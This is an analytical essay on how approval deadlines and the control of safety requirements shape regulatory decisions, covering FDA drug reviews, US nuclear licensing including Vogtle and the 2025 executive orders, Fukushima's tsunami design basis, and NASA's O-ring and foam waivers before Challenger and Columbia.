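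The FDA and Carpenter's team disagreed about which approvals were near a deadline, so drugs could easily end up in the wrong group. An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before a deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*), but Carpenter's team put only 28% in that group. They may have been counting from different dates. The 2012 study counts from a drug's first submission, but the FDA starts a new clock when a company resubmits a drug that the agency has sent back. Carpenter's team would then count a drug approved on the last day of its second review as long past its deadline, even though the FDA considered it on deadline. If so, many of the "other" drugs had been through an extra round of review, often with extra evidence, and might be safer for that reason even if nobody had rushed the rest.

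The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32.

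Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers run out of time for the last tasks. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they worried about rushing to finish labels at the end of a review. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed earlier. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed even less likely to have had a committee review, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

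In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the study's conclusion. They said the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounders (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). When they cleaned the data and added controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had already criticised the 2008 paper, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

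Two other studies are less damaging to Carpenter's case than they might seem. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But the law brought both deadlines and more staff, and their effects could have offset each other. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most of the easily counted facts in an FDA review don't predict later safety problems, and suggested that current review data may not be enough to predict them. But a careful reviewer with another month might still notice something that is hard to count.

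### December, month-ends and holidays

Some deadlines are unofficial. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at more than 8,000 approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of a month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

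Cohen and colleagues found that drug approvals rise in December, and they think reviewers are trying to finish pending work before the year ends. No regulator in their study had a formal target that would explain the rise, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. With full controls, the European estimate is statistically strong, but the American one is significant only at the 10% level. In years when a larger share of approvals fell in December, the December drugs did worse.

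This design avoids the argument over review clocks, and the study also tests several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. The effect also remained after adjusting for disease, market size and priority status. Drugs *due* for a decision in December, whenever the FDA actually approved them, had if anything slightly fewer reported problems than others. They should have had more if companies were timing weak applications to reach tired reviewers at Christmas.

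The estimate of the harm is weaker. Cohen and colleagues multiply 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 reports per drug, take 20% of the total as excess, and treat the 7.6% of reports that involve a death as lives lost. That gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions give up to 9,000. But doctors and patients can report a death without knowing whether the drug caused it, and they don't report every death that a drug causes. The calculation also leaves out patients who benefit from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if regulators are usually too cautious, laxer review in December could do more good than harm.

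One proposal is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush would get one more review in early January before going on sale. This would separate the final check from the deadline without delaying most drugs by much. But it could create a new rush in January unless the regulator set aside staff for the extra reviews.

### What a protocol agreement leaves until the end

These studies are good evidence that deadlines affect when regulators approve drugs, and weaker evidence that drugs approved in a hurry are less safe. None of them compares drugs that had a Special Protocol Assessment with drugs that did not, so they can't show whether an agreed protocol protects a decision from deadline pressure.

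There is some reason to doubt that agreeing on a trial protocol in advance would do much. An agreement can spare reviewers a late argument about whether the trial had the right endpoint, which should leave more time for other questions. But if Carpenter and colleagues are right about the cause, the trouble lies in the work on labels, warnings and outside advice. Most of that work has to wait for the results, and the agreement doesn't cover it. Similarly, a safety institution could set its pass mark a year ahead and still rush the instructions for using the system.

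More than 1,000 agreements are on file, so researchers could compare late approvals that had an agreement with those that didn't. They would have to account for why companies request agreements. A company may seek one because its endpoint is controversial, and its drug might then have more problems no matter how carefully the FDA reviewed it.

### Faster reviews in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a pilot that would cut some reviews from ten or twelve months to one or two. Companies received a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher for a specific product if it served one of five national priorities. The voucher gave them frequent contact with the FDA and a review by a multidisciplinary council (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The agency awarded 22 vouchers, none after Makary left in May 2026.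 By November the programme had reportedly been shelved, although the health department maintained that it was continuing.

Much depended on who got a voucher under this scheme. Choosing recipients is a kind of classification, and a goal as broad as a national priority leaves officials a lot of discretion. Barrie (2026), in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*, reports that experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA was choosing the winners. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency also appears to have paused publishing the letters in which it tells companies why it has not approved a drug, which may make its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

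The 1992 law paired its deadlines with money for more reviewers. The voucher reviews came after staff left en masse in 2025, and the FDA still had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Those are poor conditions for a shorter deadline, but the pilot is too small to show whether the shorter deadline did harm. At the corrected 2008 rates, about one of 22 drugs would have a severe safety problem if they resembled ordinary approvals, and about three would if they resembled approvals near a deadline. Chance could easily explain that difference, and many warnings come years after approval.

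Another scheme, announced by the FDA in September 2025, is closer to a protocol agreement. It covers treatments for very rare genetic diseases, and companies must apply before their main trial begins. The FDA can then accept one sound trial plus supporting evidence, instead of the two trials it has traditionally wanted. Settling early how much evidence is enough saves time without giving reviewers less time to examine the results.

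## Nuclear licensing and the design basis

Nuclear regulators have to agree on which disasters a plant must survive, which is a more basic question than what a drug trial must measure. This list is the plant's *design basis*, the events and conditions that its designers must plan for, such as a burst cooling pipe, an earthquake of a given strength or a flood of a given height. If the highest wave in the design basis is six metres, a sea wall that stops a six-metre wave meets the requirement, even if a wave twice as high later hits the plant.

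### How a design basis is set

US rules define a nuclear plant's design basis as the functions that each part of the plant must perform and the values that bound its design. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute quotes this definition in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). For a backup pump, the function might be to cool the reactor when the main pump fails, and the value a flow of 50 litres a second. Engineers take such values from accepted practice or calculate them from the effects of a postulated accident.

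*10 CFR 50 App A* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires designers to consider the worst natural event on record for the site and its surroundings, then add a margin because the record may be short or inaccurate. For example, if a huge tsunami strikes a coast once every 500 years on average, a 100-year record has about an 82% chance of containing none. A plant that runs for 40 years on that coast still has about an 8% chance of being hit by one.

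The company that wants to build the plant proposes the design basis and submits an analysis of how the plant would perform under it. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check the analysis, and an independent expert committee advises on it before the agency decides on a licence. The company therefore writes much of the standard its plant must meet, and the NRC decides whether that standard is strict enough. Once the plant is running, its operator must keep it consistent with the design basis, so the NRC wants design records kept current and accessible.

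### Building before the safety finding

Under the older US route, Part 50, a company first gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then applies for an operating licence when the design is final. The regulator can learn from several years of research and construction before it makes its main safety finding, but by then the plant has been built.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was lawful in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had let a company start building an experimental breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Several unions objected that the reactor would endanger their members, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a law-review note on the case. They won in the appeals court, but the Supreme Court reversed.

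Justice William Brennan's majority opinion read the Atomic Energy Act as a sequence of steps. A company gets a permit, builds, and then asks to operate, and the Commission does not have to make a positive finding that the plant will adequately protect the public until the last step. To issue the permit, the Commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at this site. Brennan pointed out that reactor technology was changing fast, so a detailed finding made at the start might soon be out of date. The company knew it was building at its own risk and might lose all the money it invested. The Court would not assume that the Commission would neglect its duty later.

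Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*. He argued that the Act set no separate safety test for the end of construction. If the company had built what the permit described, the licence would normally follow, so in his view the safety finding had to be made before construction began. He noted that Senator Hubert Humphrey had proposed an amendment to prevent companies from investing in a plant before the licensing question was settled. Humphrey withdrew it after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent.

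The Commission had admitted that nobody had yet positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a serious release. Douglas thought that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

The time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described can produce this momentum even when the regulator is honest. Suppose a plant costs $500 million to build, will produce benefits worth $600 million, and has a flaw with an expected harm of $150 million. Before construction, approving the plant would mean a net loss of $50 million, so a regulator who weighs all the costs and benefits would refuse. After construction, the $500 million has already been spent and running the plant would gain $450 million, so the same regulator would approve it despite the flaw.

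The Lake Erie reactor, Fermi 1, got its operating licence and started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without a significant release of radioactivity outside the plant. The accident doesn't show that an earlier finding would have been better, because the builders had added the plate late in the design as an extra safety measure, and a stricter review at the permit stage might never have looked at it.

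Later cases suggest that Douglas was right about the pressure but overstated it. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because of doubts about its contractors' work. The case was reopened, and Byron had a licence before the end of the year. But the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio, which was about 97% complete, abandoned it as a nuclear project in January 1984, after the NRC had halted safety-related construction over poor quality control. A regulator can evidently act against a nearly finished plant, at least when the defects are in the building work and don't call the original design into question.

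### Vogtle and its 875 acceptance criteria

The newer route, Part 52, dates from 1989 and puts the main decision before construction, much as Douglas wanted. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design before anyone picks a site. A company then applies for a *combined licence*, which allows it to build the plant and to run it if the finished plant passes checks written into the licence, known as ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria).

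| | Part 50 | Part 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Design at the start of construction | Preliminary | Certified or otherwise approved |
| Main safety finding | After most of the money is spent | Before construction |
| Last decision before operation | Whether to grant an operating licence | Whether the plant meets its acceptance criteria |
| Changes along the way | Settled in the final design | Often need a licence amendment |

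Two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, were the first to complete the Part 52 process. The NRC issued their licences in February 2012, and Unit 3's contained 875 ITAAC. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), the agency later approved 195 licence amendments for the two units. More than half also needed an exemption from the most tightly controlled part of the certified design.

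Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* reports that developers could postpone design changes until after they had the licence, provided the changes would not alter the NRC's safety findings. This led to a large backlog, so the design was less finished in 2012 than the idea of one-step licensing implies.

Many amendments corrected criteria that were needlessly exact. One test specified nitrogen to pressurise a tank, but the plant's nitrogen system wasn't ready. Compressed air would have worked as well, but the company, Southern Nuclear, needed both an amendment and an exemption to use it. Another criterion required certain cables to be inspected as installed before the NRC would allow the plant to load fuel, but workers could install those cables only after loading fuel. Several others were too vague. They called for tests under "pre-operational" conditions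 without giving a pressure or temperature, so the company and the NRC disagreed about which conditions counted.

Checks against the criteria also found real failures. NRC inspectors found that Southern Nuclear had not installed the racks for Unit 3's safety batteries the way the criteria and the approved design required, although the inspectors rated the safety significance as very low. The company and the NRC also disagreed about how to check barriers against intruders. The company wanted to confirm only that the barriers were in the right place, but the NRC wanted to know that they worked, and the company eventually tested them.

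Amendments eventually reduced Unit 3's 875 ITAAC to 398. Much of the reduction came from merging similar items and deleting duplicates, so the standard itself was not cut in half. The NRC expected a merged item to take as long to review as its parts combined, but it took about as long as a much smaller item. The agency attributes this mostly to its early review of the company's methods. That explanation is plausible, but a hurried review would also be quick, and the NRC was assessing its own work.

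The NRC was under time pressure. The average review time for an amendment rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016, and in 2017 managers set a target of finishing 90% of reviews within 180 days. Only 63% of all the Vogtle reviews were that fast, but the NRC still approved most amendments by the date the company had requested. The company could also ask to go ahead with a change during the review if it agreed to undo the work should the NRC reject the amendment. This recreates Douglas's problem on a small scale, because the NRC then has to decide on a change that may already have been built.

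The Nuclear Energy Institute (2022) wanted to go further and let builders change the top tier of a certified design at their own risk before the NRC approved the change. It argued that a plant without fuel poses no radiological danger to the public. That is true, but it doesn't address Douglas's worry that the money already spent would affect the later decision.

Southern Nuclear reported Vogtle Unit 3 complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC cleared it to load fuel five days later. Staff had drafted and reviewed the paperwork in advance, and no late problems turned up. Five days is too short for a new safety review, but Part 52 doesn't call for one at that stage. The NRC had decided whether the plant was safe in 2012 and had since amended that decision 195 times. Each amendment left a public record, which makes Vogtle a fairly good example of separation, though nobody outside the agency seems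 to have checked whether the amendments together made the plant more or less safe.

Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years late. The NRC concluded that it had not unnecessarily delayed construction. *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a group that favours nuclear power, also says the agency is not to blame for every setback. But it treats the need for a 189th amendment, over a pipe brace, as a sign that the process should be smoother.

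### Adding requirements after approval

Engineers keep learning about hazards after a plant opens. A *backfit* is a change to a plant or its procedures that the NRC imposes because of a new rule or a new reading of an old one. The *Backfitting* section of the Code of Federal Regulations normally requires the NRC to show that the change would substantially increase protection and that this increase justifies the cost. For a plant with a combined licence, this requirement applies from the day the NRC issues the licence.

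The NRC doesn't have to pass the cost test when it is making a plant comply with existing requirements, when the change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or when it is redefining what counts as adequate. If adequate protection is at stake, the NRC must impose the change. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* summarises the ruling in a lawsuit over the 1985 version of the rule. The court held that the agency may not consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate.

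Whether an operator has to make a proposed change can therefore depend on which category it falls into. Suppose a $20 million flood barrier would lower the yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000 at a plant with 20 years left to run. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the barrier prevents about $5 million of expected harm and fails the cost test. But if the NRC decides that the plant is inadequately protected without it, the operator has to build it anyway. If floods are actually ten times as likely as estimated, the benefit is about $50 million and the barrier easily passes the cost test. Underestimating a hazard can thus weaken the design basis and also make the correction seem not worth its cost.

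The rule reassures investors, who would be reluctant to pay for a plant if the regulator could keep changing its mind, as the FDA did with Amarin. The NRC says the formal review brings discipline and predictability and makes the best use of resources. The review also makes the agency consider whether a change might complicate the plant in ways that reduce safety, as the plate that came loose at Fermi 1 did. But under the rule, a known improvement may never reach an existing plant, even if the NRC would require it in a new one.

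### Fukushima's design-basis tsunami

When the Japanese government approved the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, the design basis included a tsunami 3.1 metres above the reference sea level, the height recorded at a nearby port in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), put the main buildings at 10 metres and the seawater pumps at 4 metres, which was more than enough margin by the standard of the time.

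In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Power companies had funded the work and supplied many members of the committee behind it. TEPCO used the method, raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and modified its pumps to match. In the same year, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where the engineers' method assumed none would occur.

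In 2008 TEPCO worked out what the warning would mean for the plant. Its engineers modelled an earthquake off Fukushima like one that had struck further north in 1896, and got a wave reaching 15.7 metres at the site. According to the government's investigation committee, which reported in 2011 and 2012, staff briefed Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, that June. The discussions covered a sea wall that would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. In July Muto decided to ask the civil engineers to study the question further. Meanwhile, TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant against a wave of that size, and it gave its regulator the 15.7-metre figure only on 7 March 2011.

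The tsunami came four days later and flooded the area around the first four reactors several metres deep. The plant lost nearly all its backup power, and three reactor cores melted.

The regulator had its own chances to act. In 2006 Japan adopted seismic guidelines under which designers were to consider even very rare tsunamis if they could reasonably be expected. Existing plants were also supposed to be checked against the guidelines, but the regulator left this to the operators and had no firm legal power to make them upgrade. TEPCO's final report was due in 2009, but the Japanese parliament's independent commission (2012) found that the company had privately postponed it to 2016.

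The commission, whose chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster", also found that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Years earlier, another safety body had told operators they did not need to plan for a long blackout, and had then asked them to write the justification.

TEPCO's defenders say this is hindsight, because the engineers' method was the accepted standard, experts disagreed about the 2002 warning, and the 2008 figure came from a trial calculation with an assumed earthquake. Japanese courts acquitted the former executives of criminal negligence. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for damages, because the real earthquake was much larger than the predicted one and a wall designed for the prediction would probably not have kept the water out.

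The last argument is strong against the sea wall but weaker against cheaper measures. The protection from watertight doors and generators on higher ground depends less on the wave's direction, and one Supreme Court judge dissented partly on these grounds. Other plants on the same coast had been more cautious. Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake, stood almost 15 metres above sea level because its owner had built well above its original tsunami estimate of about 3 metres. At Tokai, the owner had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new forecast, and the wall kept most of the pumps working.

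Separating safeguards from operation could not by itself have prevented the Fukushima accident. TEPCO could show that the plant met a written standard. But the nuclear industry helped write the method, TEPCO applied it, and the regulator accepted the result. When a higher tsunami estimate appeared, a TEPCO employee decided whether to take it seriously, and TEPCO would have had to pay for the seawall. Asking for more research was a reasonable response to scientific doubt, but it also left the design basis unchanged and the reactors running.

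In 2012, Japan gave a new regulator the power to impose new standards on old plants. The NRC already had that power, and in March 2012 it used the adequate-protection exception to order US plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis. It was more hesitant about making these requirements permanent. NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* describes how the agency dropped some radiation-dose requirements from its proposed rule after a commenter objected that it had not justified them as a backfit. When the commissioners approved the final rule in 2019, they voted three to two to remove a requirement that plants protect their emergency equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes. The majority preferred to address those hazards plant by plant.

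### Eighteen months to decide

In May 2025, *Executive Order 14300* (Trump, 2025) directed the NRC to set binding deadlines of at most 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether an existing one could keep running. If the NRC took longer, a cap would limit the hourly fees it could charge. The clock could stop only for delays that were the applicant's fault, so time spent on a hard safety question that was nobody's fault would still count toward the deadline.

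The order justifies this by arguing that excessive caution does harm too. By its count, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Other ways of producing electricity harm people, for example through pollution, and a regulator paid by the hour has little reason to hurry. These are fair points, but Vogtle's record suggests that unfinished designs and construction problems explain much of the delay, and a deadline for the regulator won't fix those.

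Drug approvals pile up just before the FDA's deadlines, and the same may happen at the NRC. The risk is greater at the NRC because Congress gave the FDA money for more reviewers along with its deadlines, whereas this order told the NRC to cut staff, though it allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. However, the NRC can also meet an 18-month deadline by rejecting an application.

The order also directs the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits and to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction has begun, which would strengthen the protection that the backfit rule already gives builders. It reduces the independent expert committee to the minimum the law requires. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC has since narrowed the committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant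 issues, partly to meet the deadlines. The committee's chairman supported the change.

Under another new rule, hearings on disputed licences will start before NRC staff finish their technical review, and most should end within about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The rule doesn't change the safety standards, but objectors may have to argue before they have seen the staff's conclusions. The larger revision of the standards has moved more slowly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from the summer, and the agency published another broad proposal in September. The order had set a November 2026 deadline for the final versions.

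### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

A second order, signed the same day, told the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of each reaching *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The order therefore set a minimum number of approvals before anyone had reviewed the designs. The Department of Energy would oversee the reactors itself, and they would not need an NRC licence.

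The department then rewrote its internal safety orders, cutting more than 750 pages and leaving about a third of the original length, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. It condensed seven security directives totalling over 500 pages into a single 23-page directive. The new orders dropped the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and the requirement that a named engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system. They also changed "prohibited" to "should be avoided" in places.

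The department had shared the new orders with the companies in the programme but not with the public. It published them only after Brumfiel's report, as Michigan Public (2026) recounts. Each company also had a "concierge team" to speed up its application, and the team's members reported directly to the energy secretary.

Critics objected to both the content and the secrecy. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, said that relaxing standards in secret would damage public trust. He also doubted that the cuts would save time, because detailed rules tell companies how to comply. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the changes were a "wrecking ball" to the system that had prevented another accident like Three Mile Island. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear office, thought the rule on keeping radiation doses low was worth reconsidering,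 since companies often applied it too strictly, but she wanted a public discussion of the looser environmental rules.

The companies met the deadline. Antares reached criticality on 4 June and Valar Atomics on 18 June. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced on 1 July that Deployable Energy's Unity had become the third reactor to do so, though Unity belonged to a successor to the original pilot programme. *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) reports that Aalo Atomics followed that Saturday, becoming the third company in the pilot programme to reach criticality.

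Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose company was not in the programme, told NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) that the industry had basically never done anything this fast. He thought building small reactors and testing the market was far better than another 40 years of talk. Lyman called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations". The department maintained that the rules it had cut were unnecessary and that it had not compromised safety.

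Both men have a point, because criticality is an early milestone. Unity and Aalo-X reached it at zero power, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. Valar's reactor was producing tens of kilowatts by late June, while a large power reactor produces more than a million kilowatts of electricity. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) report in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* that experts expect such reactors to take years to supply much power.

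A reactor at zero power builds up very little radioactive material, so lighter rules may well suit these tests. That would have been a good reason to write a separate standard for them, in public and before the deadline was set. Instead, once the deadline was set, the department that had to meet it changed the standard and showed it to the companies first.

The results may also count towards commercial licences. Trump's order told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy Department had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants can use data from the test reactors, but they must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. How much protection these requirements give will depend on whether reviewers, who have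 18 months to decide, examine the evidence for the Energy Department's conclusions.

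## Control over safety requirements in spaceflight and aviation

When the US Energy Department rewrote the rules for its test reactors, the officials who had to meet the deadline also controlled the safety requirements. NASA ran the space shuttle program in much the same way, and the investigations of the shuttle's two fatal accidents documented in unusual detail how managers used that control.

### The seals on Challenger's boosters

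The space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal in the burning gas, the second as a backup. By 1982 tests had shown that the joint could flex under pressure and leave the second ring useless, so NASA reclassified the joint as one that could destroy the shuttle if a single seal failed. In March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, an official waived the requirement for a backup. Two managers later said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, reported this history in 1986.

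In June 1985, engineers took apart a space shuttle booster from an April flight and found that a primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.171 inches, well beyond the 0.090-inch maximum their model predicted. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint remained in place until someone fixed the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights.

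Mulloy told the commission that a constraint meant he had to "address" the problem before each launch by checking whether the latest damage fell within past experience. That check gets easier to pass as the damage gets worse, because each shuttle that returns with a burnt ring widens the range of damage that counts as past experience. Under NASA's rules, constraints should have gone to the programme's senior managers, but they knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

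In December 1985 Marshall asked the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, to close problems that had long been open. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the request to close this one while his team was still looking for a fix. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error. Challenger launched five days later with no waiver on file.

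### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past its first ring. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F.

Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, and that Thiokol wanted to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch". The lack of a criterion was a poor reason to assume that the cold was safe, because NASA lacked one only because nobody had settled how cold was too cold. A supporter of precommitment might still sympathise with Mulloy, since the engineers had taken their proposed minimum temperature from the coldest flight so far and could not say exactly where the danger began.

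NASA had called off the launch that same day because of crosswinds. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of that limit. The contrast is good evidence that people can keep to a written criterion under pressure. However, the wind delayed the launch by only a day, whereas Mulloy feared the temperature limit could delay it until April.

Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and Lund dropped his objection. He later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove its boosters were ready, but that night it felt it had to prove they were not. The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

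The engineers' evidence was stronger than they realised. The people on the call had compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern by temperature. Across all flights, rings had heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the data, but a chart of all 24 flights would still have given Lund much of the proof he thought he needed.

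### How damage became normal

When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident, she believed managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She changed her mind when she read the original documents. The actions she had thought were violations were consistent with NASA's rules, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. She also concluded that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA managers used, as she explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

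Vaughan called the process *normalisation of deviance*. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, tried a fix and judged the remaining risk acceptable. No single step was large enough to look reckless, but each review started from the previous judgement instead of from the original design, in which gas was never supposed to touch the rings.

The commission identified at least one violation, the failure to report the launch constraint to senior managers. If Vaughan is right about most of the rest, though, the case is more worrying for anyone who relies on formal waivers than dishonesty would be. An institution can catch a dishonest manager, but here people who mostly followed the procedure eroded the requirement over several years.

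### Columbia and the 3,233 waivers

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. NASA required that the tank not shed debris, but foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. After a strike the previous October, the review for the next flight classed foam loss as an "accepted risk" and the shuttle kept flying. Linda Ham, who chaired Columbia's mission team, later called the reasoning behind that decision "lousy".

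NASA was trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the schedule, combined with shrinking resources, had gradually led managers and engineers to miss signs of danger.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing. NASA asked the military to prepare to take them but cancelled the request within 90 minutes, after Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, found nobody with an official "requirement" for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, heard about a possible request and left the decision to the shuttle's managers. As with Challenger, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but they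 lacked the pictures that could have proved it.

O'Connor's deference was consistent with how NASA had organised its safety staff. The shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and so had to independently assess work that included their own.

The board also counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. It granted a waiver whenever it couldn't redesign or replace a part, and some parts, such as wings, can't have backups, so the percentage is less alarming than it sounds. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review, which is harder to excuse.

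### An independent owner for the requirements

The independent technical authority that the board recommended would control the shuttle's requirements and waivers, verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly, according to a list of duties published by Spaceflight Now. Headquarters would fund it directly. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

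The power to decide what counted as an anomaly may have been as important as the power to waive requirements. Before Challenger, the booster managers had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that senior managers reviewed. Before Columbia, one of the main problem databases included foam strikes only if somebody had declared them anomalies. If the programme had lost the power to waive requirements but kept the power to classify problems, it could still have kept awkward problems from reaching the new authority.

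The board took its model partly from the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy restricted the depth and manoeuvres of its submarines until each had passed an independent recertification. Its safety programme rarely grants waivers, and project managers cannot adjust a requirement without approval from the organisations that own and verify it. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The checks may not explain all of this difference, because the Air Force and commercial customers may have used different rockets and spent different amounts on them.

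NASA first gave authority over the requirements to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. According to the task group that monitored NASA's reforms, in an assessment published by SpaceRef, this took the requirements out of the programme's direct control and provided a check on waivers. NASA also created a separate engineering and safety centre to run its own tests and analyses, as described in its 2004 plan.

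After shuttle flights resumed in 2005 following the accident, NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the engineering departments at the agency's centres. Engineers there knew the hardware better, but they also worked closely with the people they might have to refuse. The experiments on new decision-makers suggest that reviewers can adopt the preferences of such colleagues.

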